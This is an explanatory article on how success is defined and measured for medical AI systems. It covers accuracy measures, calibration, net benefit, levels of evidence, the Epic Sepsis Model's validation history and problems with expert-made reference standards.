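# Defining and measuring success for AI systems in healthcare

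## What counts as success for a medical AI system?

Medical AI systems are computer programs that help to detect disease, predict its course or advise on care. Developers build them by fitting a statistical model to many past examples, such as scans with known diagnoses, instead of writing the medical rules by hand. The model then gives an output for each new patient. "Success" can mean correct answers on a test, better decisions by doctors, healthier patients or lower costs. A system can achieve one of these without the others, so the claim that medical AI "works" means little unless the reader knows which one was measured.

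Most of the systems that researchers have studied are image readers, risk scores or large language models (LLMs). Image readers analyse X-rays, scans or photographs. *How does artificial intelligence in radiology improve efficiency and health outcomes?* (van Leeuwen, de Rooij and colleagues, 2021) describes their use in stroke care, where the software checks a CT scan for a blocked artery in the brain and alerts the treatment team directly. Risk scores turn a patient's data into a probability. For example, ADNEX estimates before an operation how likely a woman's ovarian tumour is to be malignant, and her doctors can use the figure to decide whether to refer her to a cancer centre. LLMs, which are trained on text, answer questions in free text. A person with a rash can describe it to a chatbot and ask whether to see a doctor.

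### Scoring a system against the right answer

Investigators usually test a system by running it on a set of cases and comparing its output with a reference standard, the source of the "right answer". This may be a biopsy, a later outcome such as death within a year, or the judgment of a panel of experts. A benchmark is a fixed set of cases or questions with a scoring rule, so that different developers can compare their systems. Questions from medical licensing examinations have served as benchmarks for LLMs. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites 80–90% correct answers on the US examination for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 86.5% on similar questions for Google's Med-PaLM 2.

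For a system that gives a yes-or-no output, the two basic measures are sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears. Neither answers the question that a patient with a positive result will ask, which is how likely it is that the alarm is right. That share, the positive predictive value, also depends on prevalence, meaning how common the condition is among the people tested. Take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and use it on 1,000 people:

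| | 1% have the condition | 20% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 10 | 200 |
| True alarms | 9 | 180 |
| Missed cases | 1 | 20 |
| People without the condition | 990 | 800 |
| False alarms | 99 | 80 |
| Correctly cleared | 891 | 720 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 9 of 108 (8%) | 180 of 260 (69%) |

As a formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

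The test is the same in both columns. A developer who tries it in a specialist clinic, where many patients are ill, will see mostly correct alarms, but a family doctor who then uses it on healthy-looking people will see mostly false ones. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, doesn't show this difference because it is 90% in both columns. Accuracy can also be high for a useless program, such as one that clears everybody, which is right for 99% of the people in the first column but finds none of the ten who are ill.

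Many systems give a probability, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. Doctors often use 10% for ADNEX. However, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that clinicians from different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% defensible, depending on how they weigh a missed cancer against needless major surgery.

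The AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold, is the probability that a system ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. In a study of 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, the ADNEX model had an AUC of 0.91. This means that it gives a random woman with a malignant tumour a higher probability of cancer than a random woman with a benign one about 91 times in 100.

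The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so it can stay high even when the predicted probabilities are absurd. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but doctors following the model would then advise against advanced surgery even for a woman who almost certainly has cancer. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur, would reveal this error. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 women a 30% risk of cancer, about 30 of them turn out to have it.

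They think good ranking and good calibration together are not enough to justify using a model, because neither reflects how much harm each kind of error does. They also reject the idea of an AUC threshold above which a model counts as "useful".

### Six levels between a clear image and a benefit to society

Radiologists met this problem long before the current wave of AI. Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, arranged the possible evidence for an imaging technique in six levels. Success at each lower level is logically necessary for success at the levels above, they argued, but does not guarantee it. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, use a version adapted to AI software, with measures typical of each level:

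| Level | What a study has to show | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | The software runs reliably | Same result on repeated runs, error rate |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Its output matches the reference standard | Sensitivity, specificity, AUC |
| 3. Clinician's thinking | Clinicians reach different or better diagnoses with it | Radiologists' performance with and without the software |
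| 4. Treatment | Patients receive different care | Changes in treatment or follow-up examinations |
| 5. Patient outcome | Patients fare better | Survival, illness, quality of life |
| 6. Value to society | The gain is worth its cost | Cost per year of life, adjusted for its quality |

A hypothetical example shows how a program can do well at the lower levels without improving patients' health. A hospital buys a program that marks lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, on chest X-rays. The program gives the same result when staff run an image twice (level 1). Among 100 patients who each have a nodule, it marks 95 (level 2). The hospital's radiologists find 88 of the nodules unaided, and the program marks 9 of the 12 they miss. But the radiologists have seen many false marks and dismiss 4 of the 9, so their diagnosis changes for only 5 patients (level 3). Three of these patients were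 already due for a detailed CT scan, so their care doesn't change, while the other two have an operation (level 4). One of the two has a harmless nodule, and the other has a cancer so slow that it would never have caused trouble (level 5). Despite its 95% sensitivity, the program has led to two needless operations and no gain in health, and the hospital has paid for the licence and the follow-up of every false mark (level 6).

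If the radiologists were less skilled or the cancers grew faster, the same program could save lives. The 95% does not predict which of these will happen. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) notes that two systems with identical technical performance can lead to entirely different results, because a clinician stands between the output and the patient. It also suggests that radiologists may look less hard at an image on which a trusted program marks nothing. This could leave the invented hospital worse off than before, because the program leaves 2 nodules unmarked that the radiologists would have found alone. The paper proposes this effect as a hypothesis and does not measure it.

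The ladder suits some systems badly because it assumes that software helps by supplying better diagnostic information, and much medical AI has another purpose. Van Leeuwen and colleagues describe a model that predicts which patients will miss an imaging appointment. Telephone reminders to those at highest risk cut missed appointments from 19.3% to 15.9% without changing any diagnosis. An image reader that halves reading time but changes no diagnoses would show no benefit at level 3, yet may still be well worth buying. The levels are best used to check one inference, that a more accurate system will improve health.

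Companies sell many medical AI products with only low-level evidence or none. Antonissen and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed studies of 173 radiology AI products on sale in Europe. They found none for 34% of the products, down from 64% of 100 products in 2020. For another 35%, the evidence went no higher than level 2, and 31% had at least one study at level 3 or higher. The search ended in March 2023, so these figures may have improved since. But the 31% is generous, because a study showing that radiologists read scans more accurately with the software is enough to put a product in that group, whether or not any patient benefited.

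### Whose success?

People also disagree about what a system is for. Developers need a number they can improve and compare, and the AUC serves that purpose well. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. One expert said that "we often try to get that AUC as high as possible" and wondered whether a model that picked out the patients who do worst or best would be more useful. The clinicians wanted to know about false positives and false negatives at the threshold where they would have to act. One said that a model with an AUC of 0.88 is still not good if its balance of sensitivity and specificity is wrong for the question at hand. Sixteen volunteers cannot represent two professions, but the AUC does omit the information these clinicians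 wanted, because it summarises performance across all thresholds.

Patients may care about things that accuracy measures don't capture. Bielick and colleagues list the quality of communication, respect for a person's culture and values, and human contact. They argue that benchmarks reflect what institutions and developers care about, such as diagnostic accuracy, speed and the ability to serve many sites. They are making an argument about priorities and did not survey patients, but they cite a review in which only 30% of studies of AI in use had meaningfully involved patients or community members in designing the evaluation.

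A hospital whose imaging workload is growing faster than its staff may count a program as a success if it saves time without causing more disease to be missed. In the United Kingdom, CT examinations rose by 54% and MRI examinations by 48% between 2013 and 2018, while the radiology workforce grew by 19%, according to van Leeuwen and colleagues.

Insurers and public health schemes want health gains that justify the cost, but their payment rules can make a product commercially successful without improving health. In 2002, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms gained approval for reimbursement in the United States, and its sales and use rose quickly. Studies in 2007 and 2015 then showed that the software did not improve detection rates in practice, and clinics can no longer claim a separate payment for it. Payment arrangements can also discourage the purchase of useful software.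 Software that speeds up stroke treatment may spare patients years of disability and save payers the cost of years of care, but the radiology department may have to buy it out of this year's budget.

### Three kinds of study

How much a result can prove depends on how the investigators obtained it. A retrospective test uses data that already exist. Under STARD, the reporting checklist that *Has the quality of reporting improved* applies to radiology articles, a study is prospective if the investigators planned the data collection before anyone performed the test and the reference standard, and retrospective if they planned it afterwards. Retrospective tests are cheap and fast, and they can include many cases of rare diseases, but they leave out everything that happens after the system produces its output. For example, researchers at a German university hospital used old chest X-rays to simulate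 a program that moves urgent images to the front of the queue. The simulated delay before a report on a critical finding fell from 80 minutes to between 35 and 50, but the study did not shorten any real patient's wait.

A prospective study follows new patients as they arrive, including those with poor images or unusual cases. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) reviews one from Sweden, in which primary care clinicians used a dermoscopy application, which analyses magnified images of the skin. The application reached an AUC of 0.960 for melanoma. Every lesion went through the usual work-up whatever the application showed, so the study could not show whether the application would have changed anyone's care. Jain and colleagues rate the study at high risk of bias, partly because the clinicians chose which lesions to include.

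In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives care with the system and who receives a comparator, such as usual care, a doctor without reference books or an older program. A weak comparator makes the system look more effective. Because the groups differ only by chance at the start, a difference at the end that is too large to be due to chance suggests that the system caused it. In one such trial, a program that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% of patients to 2.1%.

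That trial's endpoint, the outcome a study is designed to compare, was a diagnosis, which is not in itself an improvement in health. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US drug regulator and the National Institutes of Health, defines a clinical outcome as one that reflects how a person "feels, functions or survives". A surrogate is an outcome measured in place of the one that matters to patients. Using a surrogate saves time and money, and is sound to the extent that other evidence ties it to the real outcome. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* includes 54 randomised trials, one of which studied 168 adults with diabetes and depression. In that trial, an app that adapted its messages to each user raised daily steps by 19% over 24 weeks, compared with 3.9% for a control app and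 1.6% for random messages. If the aim is to relieve depression or prevent the complications of diabetes, the step count is a surrogate, and the trial's success depends on a link between steps and those outcomes, which the step count alone cannot establish.

A medical AI system may score well on accuracy without benefiting patients. Jain and colleagues found only ten studies of AI support for clinicians in routine primary care that met their criteria. Two were trials that measured outcomes important to patients, and neither showed a benefit. Ten studies are far too few to show that there is no benefit, but they don't justify inferring one from accuracy.

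The other problem is that human judgement may not be accurate enough to assess a system that exceeds it. Suppose a panel of experts supplies the reference answers and is wrong in one case out of ten. A system that never errs will then score 90%, lower than the 100% scored by a system that copies all the panel's mistakes.

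## Why can an accurate risk score fail to help patients?

Even when every outcome label is correct, a risk score can rank patients well and still lead to worse decisions than using no score. This is because the AUC measures how well the score ranks patients, but not its calibration or the harm that each kind of error does.

The ADNEX model, for example, ranked women with ovarian tumours well by cancer risk, but its probabilities were too low. Van Calster and colleagues found 23% more cancers than it predicted. A surgeon who reserved advanced surgery for women with a predicted risk above 10% would therefore have excluded some women whose actual risk was above 10%.

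### The price of a false alarm

Net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in a 2006 paper on decision curve analysis, combines missed cases and false alarms in one number. It starts from the risk at which a doctor would act, called p here. Someone who would operate at a 10% risk, but no lower, accepts ten operations to treat one cancer, and so nine needless operations per cancer. For this doctor, the harm of a false alarm is one ninth of the benefit of a true one. For any p, the ratio is p/(1 − p), which gives the formula:

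net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true alarms, FP the number of false alarms and n the number of patients. Take 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, and two invented models that raise simple yes-or-no alarms:

| | True alarms | False alarms | Net benefit at p = 10% | Net benefit at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 270 | 0.050 | 0.0658 |
| Model B | 90 | 450 | 0.040 | 0.0663 |
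| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0.0526 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For model A at p = 10%, the sum is 0.080 − 0.270 × 1/9 = 0.050. This is as good as finding 50 of the ill patients with no false alarms.

Model B finds ten more ill patients than model A but raises 180 more false alarms. It is better than A for anyone who would accept 18 false alarms to find one more ill patient, which means anyone with a p below about 5.3%. Most doctors may accept that if an alarm leads to a cheap blood test, but few would if it leads to major surgery. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference, because it is 71% for A and 54% for B whatever the alarm leads to. Below a p of about 2.2%, treating everyone is better than using either model.

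Real models usually give probabilities, so the number of alarms also changes with p. Researchers therefore plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit across the range of thresholds that doctors consider reasonable. A model is worth considering if its curve lies above the curves for both "treat everyone" and "treat nobody".

ADNEX passes this test at every threshold from 5% to 40%, but by less than its AUC might suggest. At 10%, its net benefit was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving every woman advanced surgery. Using the model instead would have spared 296 women needless advanced surgery but missed 20 cancers. At this threshold, avoiding nine needless operations counts as much as treating one cancer, so the 296 avoided operations equal about 33 cancers treated. The net gain is therefore about 13 cancers treated among 894 women. The margin is small because almost half of these women had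 cancer, so operating on all of them was already a fairly good policy.

Net benefit also shows the problem with dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. No woman would reach the 10% threshold, so the model's net benefit would fall to zero, and surgeons would do far better to operate on everyone.

The final version of this guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), reviews 32 measures. It recommends four essential things to report: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure such as net benefit with its decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks of people with and without the condition. One of its criteria is that a measure be "proper", meaning that a model with wrong probabilities can't be expected to score better than one with the right probabilities. Accuracy fails this criterion at most thresholds that matter in medicine. So does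 the F1 score, a popular average of sensitivity and positive predictive value, which also leaves out the people a model correctly clears.

When Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's probabilities, which had been too low, nearly all the summary measures of this kind got worse, even though the model had improved. More women passed the 10% threshold, so the model missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and accuracy gives both errors equal weight.

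Net benefit also has limits. Choosing p requires a judgement about harms, and patients differ on this as much as doctors do. The calculation also assumes that acting on a true alarm does some good. Investigators usually compute net benefit from existing records, without changing anyone's treatment, so a high value is a reason to test the model in a trial with patients but can't replace that trial.

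### Choosing the wrong target

All these measures compare a prediction with the outcome the developer chose to predict. If that outcome is a poor stand-in for the one that matters, a model can predict it almost perfectly and still direct care to the wrong people.

The best-known case is a commercial program that US health systems used to pick patients for extra support. It was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, so the program ranked Black patients as less in need.

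An accurate risk score can fail to help patients when it predicts cost instead of need. Of two people with equally severe diabetes, one might see specialists regularly and have care that costs $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to reach a clinic and has care that costs $5,000. A program that predicted both figures exactly would still offer the extra help to the first person. Cost is a tempting target because every insurer records it, whereas somebody has to define and measure need.

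Doctors can create the same mismatch by using a sound model for a question it wasn't built to answer. Mingels and colleagues describe INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in women who have completed treatment. In one study, investigators used it to help choose the first treatment, and it led to inadequate recommendations.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The history of the Epic Sepsis Model also involves a dispute about targets. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released the model in 2018 to warn staff of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company's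 documents, and results it had reported with researchers at other health systems, gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis score on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUC of 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that, at the threshold the hospital used, sensitivity was 33%, specificity was 83%, and 12% of alarms were correct.

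Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, so these percentages mean that the score caught about 840 cases, missed about 1,700 and raised about 6,100 false alarms. For a hospital willing to check nine patients needlessly to catch one case, the net benefit is about 0.004, equivalent to catching four cases per 1,000 hospitalisations with no false alarms. This is a small benefit, far less than a buyer would expect from an AUC of 0.8.

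Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. One of the investigators said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The score also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so some of the score's apparent ability to predict sepsis may have come from their judgment. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs at other hospitals ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

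Epic released a second version in November 2022. As *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains, each hospital trains it on its own data, and the target is now Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. To compare them, the investigators set the threshold at each site so that the score caught 60% of sepsis cases:

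| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score that triggers an alarm | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version is clearly better than the first, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. It also gave useful warning in the cases it caught. Depending on the site, the alarm typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before a clinician first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test.

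MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. A score of 30 would have triggered an alarm in Michigan and Oregon but not at the other two hospitals, so a hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. Staff would also have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

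The 60% figure is also generous. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the investigators left out patients who developed sepsis before a usable score existed. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of cases.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first. The 2026 study was not designed to measure whether either version reduces deaths.

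### How treatment distorts the measured accuracy

The four health systems were already using the second version's alarms when the investigators measured its accuracy, which makes the results harder to interpret. Under the Sepsis-3 rules, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff take a culture and give antibiotics, and an alarm can prompt a doctor to do both. Some patients may therefore have met the definition because of the alarm, and the score's predictions for them would have been counted as correct.

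Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their figures. They note that recorded sepsis was no more common than before the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring. But the hospitals had used the old version's alarms until then, so the comparison can't show how many cases doctors would have recorded without any alarm.

Successful treatment has the opposite effect. Suppose that 100 patients on a ward would deteriorate without help. A score flags 80 of them, and prompt treatment saves 60 of the 80. The hospital's records contain 40 deteriorations: the 20 patients the score missed and the 20 it flagged but treatment couldn't save. Sensitivity calculated from these records is 20 out of 40, or 50%, instead of 80%, because the 60 patients who were saved count as false alarms.

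Effective treatment lowers a score's measured sensitivity because it prevents the outcomes the score correctly predicted. If doctors saved all 80 flagged patients, the only remaining cases would be the 20 the score missed, and its measured sensitivity would be zero. A hospital that judged the score by this number would switch off an alarm that was helping doctors save most of the patients at risk.

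A risk score can keep looking accurate while it harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from the care of people with incurable cancer. Because radiotherapy has side effects, a hospital decides to give it only to the patients most likely to survive six months. Its researchers build a model that correctly predicts shorter survival for people with fast-growing tumours, so these patients stop receiving radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited most from it.

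Invented numbers make the effect on the AUC visible. There are 100 patients with each type of tumour, and radiotherapy does nothing for the survival of those with slow-growing ones:

| | Six-month survivors, slow-growing | Six-month survivors, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone has radiotherapy | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.66 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.75 |

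A model predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will do badly, and clinicians leave them untreated. Twenty more people die within six months as a result, which makes the prediction more accurate and raises the model's AUC.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this isn't a freak result. In a simple setting with two groups of patients, if a treatment helps both groups and doctors give it only to the group with the better outlook, the AUC can't fall. Whether the patients gain depends on what doctors did before. If nobody had received the treatment earlier, the same policy would also raise the AUC, but this time because the group with the better outlook did even better. In simulations, harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 in some cases, without extreme treatment effects.

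The proofs assume that doctors previously treated everybody or nobody, which is rarely true in real hospitals. They still show that a score can be unsafe even when its AUC is stable or rising.

Checking calibration would help in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. But a score that helps save lives also becomes miscalibrated, because fewer of the flagged patients die than it predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions. Either treatment didn't change, or it changed only for patients on whom the change had no effect.

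That conclusion seems too strong, because the proof covers only the predicted outcome and patients care about other outcomes too. If a score lets doctors stop a burdensome treatment for patients it doesn't help, survival will stay the same and the predictions will remain correct, but those patients will be spared the side effects.

### What a staged introduction can recover

A hospital's results may change after it introduces a score for unrelated reasons, such as better staffing, a new drug or the end of a bad flu season, so a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test. Investigators randomly choose which caregivers have access to the score, then compare the outcomes of the two groups' patients. Randomising caregivers or whole wards works better than randomising patients, because a doctor who sees the score for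 one patient may also treat the next one differently.

Such a trial can also measure the score's true accuracy if the computer calculates it in every ward but shows it only in some. Suppose the earlier ward, where 100 patients would deteriorate without alarms, is compared with a similar ward where staff don't see the score. The records of the ward without alarms contain all 100 deteriorations, and 80 of these patients had a high score, so the sensitivity is 80%. The ward with alarms has 40 deteriorations, so the benefit to patients is 60 fewer deteriorations, which can't be calculated from any measure of accuracy.

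Hospitals that want every ward to end up with the score can introduce it in stages, in a random order. Each month, investigators compare the wards that already have it with those still waiting, so a flu season affects both sides. This design depends more on statistical adjustment than a simple two-group trial does, because the data with the score come mostly from later months. The comparison also ends when the last ward starts using the score, so if the measured accuracy falls a year later, the hospital can no longer tell whether the score has got worse or the treatment has got better.

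Neither design identifies the patients who survived because of the score. The result also applies to one score combined with one way of responding to it, so a hospital with fewer nurses to answer the alarms could benefit less from the same software.

A clean comparison can be hard to make once a model is in use. Wong and colleagues write that it would have been ideal to run both versions of the Epic model silently side by side, but the four health systems already depended on the alarms to care for patients.

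## What happens when the answer key is uncertain or wrong?

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model scored worse in Michigan than in its maker's tests, partly because sepsis was defined differently in the two evaluations. In much of medicine, the reference standard is even less settled because it consists of the opinions of one or more experts. A system's score then depends on how those experts worked and how often they were wrong.

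AI developers often call the reference standard "ground truth". In medical imaging, this standard is often an interpretation of an image. According to *Position*, a paper on the concept, the term comes from remote sensing, where it meant measurements taken at ground level rather than interpretations of images taken from afar.

### How experts produce the reference answers

The cheapest way to create an answer key is to rely on one reader, often the radiologist who wrote the original report. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) warns that when an LLM extracts the findings from these reports, its errors distort the evaluation too.

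Investigators who have several readers can combine their answers. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes a US hospital where staff averaged two radiologists' estimates of a child's bone age. For yes-or-no questions, a majority vote is common. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. Five radiologists independently recorded what they saw in each X-ray, and the majority answer became the reference.

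The people grading the images can also discuss the difficult cases. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked a radiologist and two radiologists in training to grade 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). The three graders first worked alone, without seeing the existing labels. If they all put a knee clearly on the same side of the line between healthy and arthritic, that answer was final. Otherwise they met and agreed on a grade.

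A specialist panel may know much more about each patient than the test under study can show. In *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of a disorder of the tube between the middle ear and the back of the nose, six experts saw each patient's history, examination, hearing tests and response to earlier treatment. The investigators withheld the results of the tests they were evaluating, with one exception. A panel that knows a test's result may base its diagnosis on it, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. The experts worked in two groups, and both groups assessed 20 of the patients so that the investigators could check whether the groups agreed.

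### How often experts disagree

The three knee readers agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. Their kappa, a common measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.18 for the exact grade and 0.38 for whether the knee was healthy or arthritic. Although 84% of the grades were within one step of each other, one step can decide whether a knee counts as diseased. After discussion, the readers put 23 of the 50 knees in grade 1, which is neither clearly healthy nor clearly arthritic.

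Agreement on the chest X-rays depended on what the five radiologists were looking for:

| Finding | All five agreed | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 162 | 196 | 142 |
| Lung opacity (a cloudy area) | 269 | 125 | 106 |
| Tubes, pacemakers and other devices | 345 | 105 | 50 |

The radiologists unanimously agreed on whether the heart was enlarged in only a third of the images. In more than a quarter, the answer counted as correct would have reversed if one radiologist had changed their judgment.

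### Three reasons for disagreement

Sometimes a case has a correct answer, but experts miss it. Lebovitz and colleagues cite an estimate that US radiologists miss up to 12% of breast cancers on the first mammogram. A biopsy or a later diagnosis can reveal that a "no cancer" label was wrong.

Sometimes the available evidence doesn't settle the question. A patient's heart has a definite size, but a blurred X-ray may be consistent with both a normal and an enlarged heart. The best answer from that image alone is a probability, but a yes-or-no answer key gives it no credit while giving full marks to a lucky guess.

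Other questions have no single right answer. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses plasma cells in bone marrow, which range gradually from normal to highly abnormal. One criterion for diagnosing myeloma, a blood cancer, is that these cells make up at least 10% of the marrow. Suppose a sample of 200 cells contains 18 clear plasma cells and 6 borderline ones. A specialist who excludes the borderline cells gets 9%, and one who includes them gets 12%. Gitau argues that neither is simply wrong, because they apply slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written down.

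A majority vote hides the difference between these situations. It gives a missed cancer, an unreadable image and a borderline cell one definite label each, and a system loses the same number of points for contradicting any of them.

### Why a perfect system can score badly

The effect of errors in the reference is easiest to calculate when each case has a true answer. Suppose the system and the reference make errors independently, meaning that the patients the reference misjudges are no harder for the system than other patients with the same true condition.

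The system's apparent sensitivity is the share of the reference's positives that it flags. Some of these people are ill, and the system flags them at a rate equal to its true sensitivity. The others are healthy people whom the reference wrongly marked as ill, and the system flags them at its own false-alarm rate. With π for prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity:

apparent sensitivity = [π × Se(ref) × Se(sys) + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp(ref)) × (1 − Sp(sys))] ÷ [π × Se(ref) + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp(ref))]

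Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are ill, and the reference has 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It marks 85 of the ill people and 45 of the 900 healthy people as positive, 130 in all. A perfect system flags the 85 and clears the 45, so its apparent sensitivity is 85/130, or 65%. It also flags the 15 ill people the reference missed, and these count as false alarms.

Now compare it with an imitator that flags 80% of the reference's positives, right or wrong, and nobody else. It finds 68 of the 100 ill people and raises 36 false alarms:

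| | True sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | 100% | 100% | 65% | 98% |
| Second expert, as good as the reference, with independent errors | 85% | 95% | 57% | 94% |
| Imitator | 68% | 96% | 80% | 100% |

The imitator beats the perfect system on both apparent measures while missing a third of the patients.

The second expert's score matters because studies often compare a system with doctors, using the same answer key for both. If everyone's errors are independent, the perfect system still scores higher than this expert, but its measured lead in sensitivity is 8 points instead of the true 15. The order reverses only when the system or the doctor makes the same mistakes as the answer key. This may well happen with a system trained on labels from the experts who produced the key, or with a doctor who trained in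 the same department as them. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) notes that shared errors can bias apparent performance in either direction.

The problem is worse for rare diseases. Measured against the same reference, a perfect system would appear to have a sensitivity of 94% if half the people were ill, but only 15% if 1% were. In the second case, about 85% of the people the reference labeled as ill would be healthy.

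Scoring a system by its agreement with experts can therefore hide that it is better than they are and reward it for imitating them. Kidney specialists face this problem even when no AI is involved. They have long used creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to detect sudden kidney damage, but it can stay normal while the kidneys are failing. *Perioperative acute kidney injury* points out that researchers looked for new markers because of this weakness, then judged them against creatinine as the "gold standard". When a new marker rises while creatinine stays normal, this comparison counts an error, although *Biomarkers for early diagnosis of AKI in the ICU* explains that the marker may have either detected real damage or raised a false alarm.

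Changing the answer key changed the result of a study by Baltay and colleagues, in which 51 high-school students labeled the 50 knee X-rays with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI. Scored against the public database's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI's help. Scored against the three readers' answers, with the 23 grade 1 images left out, it rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Leaving out images makes a real effect harder to detect, but the gain was still not statistically significant when the investigators put the 23 back, whether they counted them as healthy or as arthritic.

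The experiment shows that the measured benefit depends on the answer key, but it doesn't establish which key is more accurate. The AI had learned from the database's labels, so shared mistakes could explain the difference. However, the benefit had been concentrated on the indeterminate images, where it is unclear whether either key was right. The new panel had a low kappa, so its labels may not have been more accurate than the old ones.

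### What one hospital found behind the scores

Lebovitz and colleagues spent 11 months in 2019 observing how radiologists at a US hospital decided whether to adopt five AI tools, only one of them from a commercial vendor. The radiologists were impressed at first by the published AUCs, such as 0.989 for the bone-age tool, but they also asked who had supplied the developers' reference answers. For the bone-age, brain-tumour and chest X-ray tools, this "ground truth" came from expert readings. The radiologists accepted this at first and mainly wanted to know how experienced the experts were.

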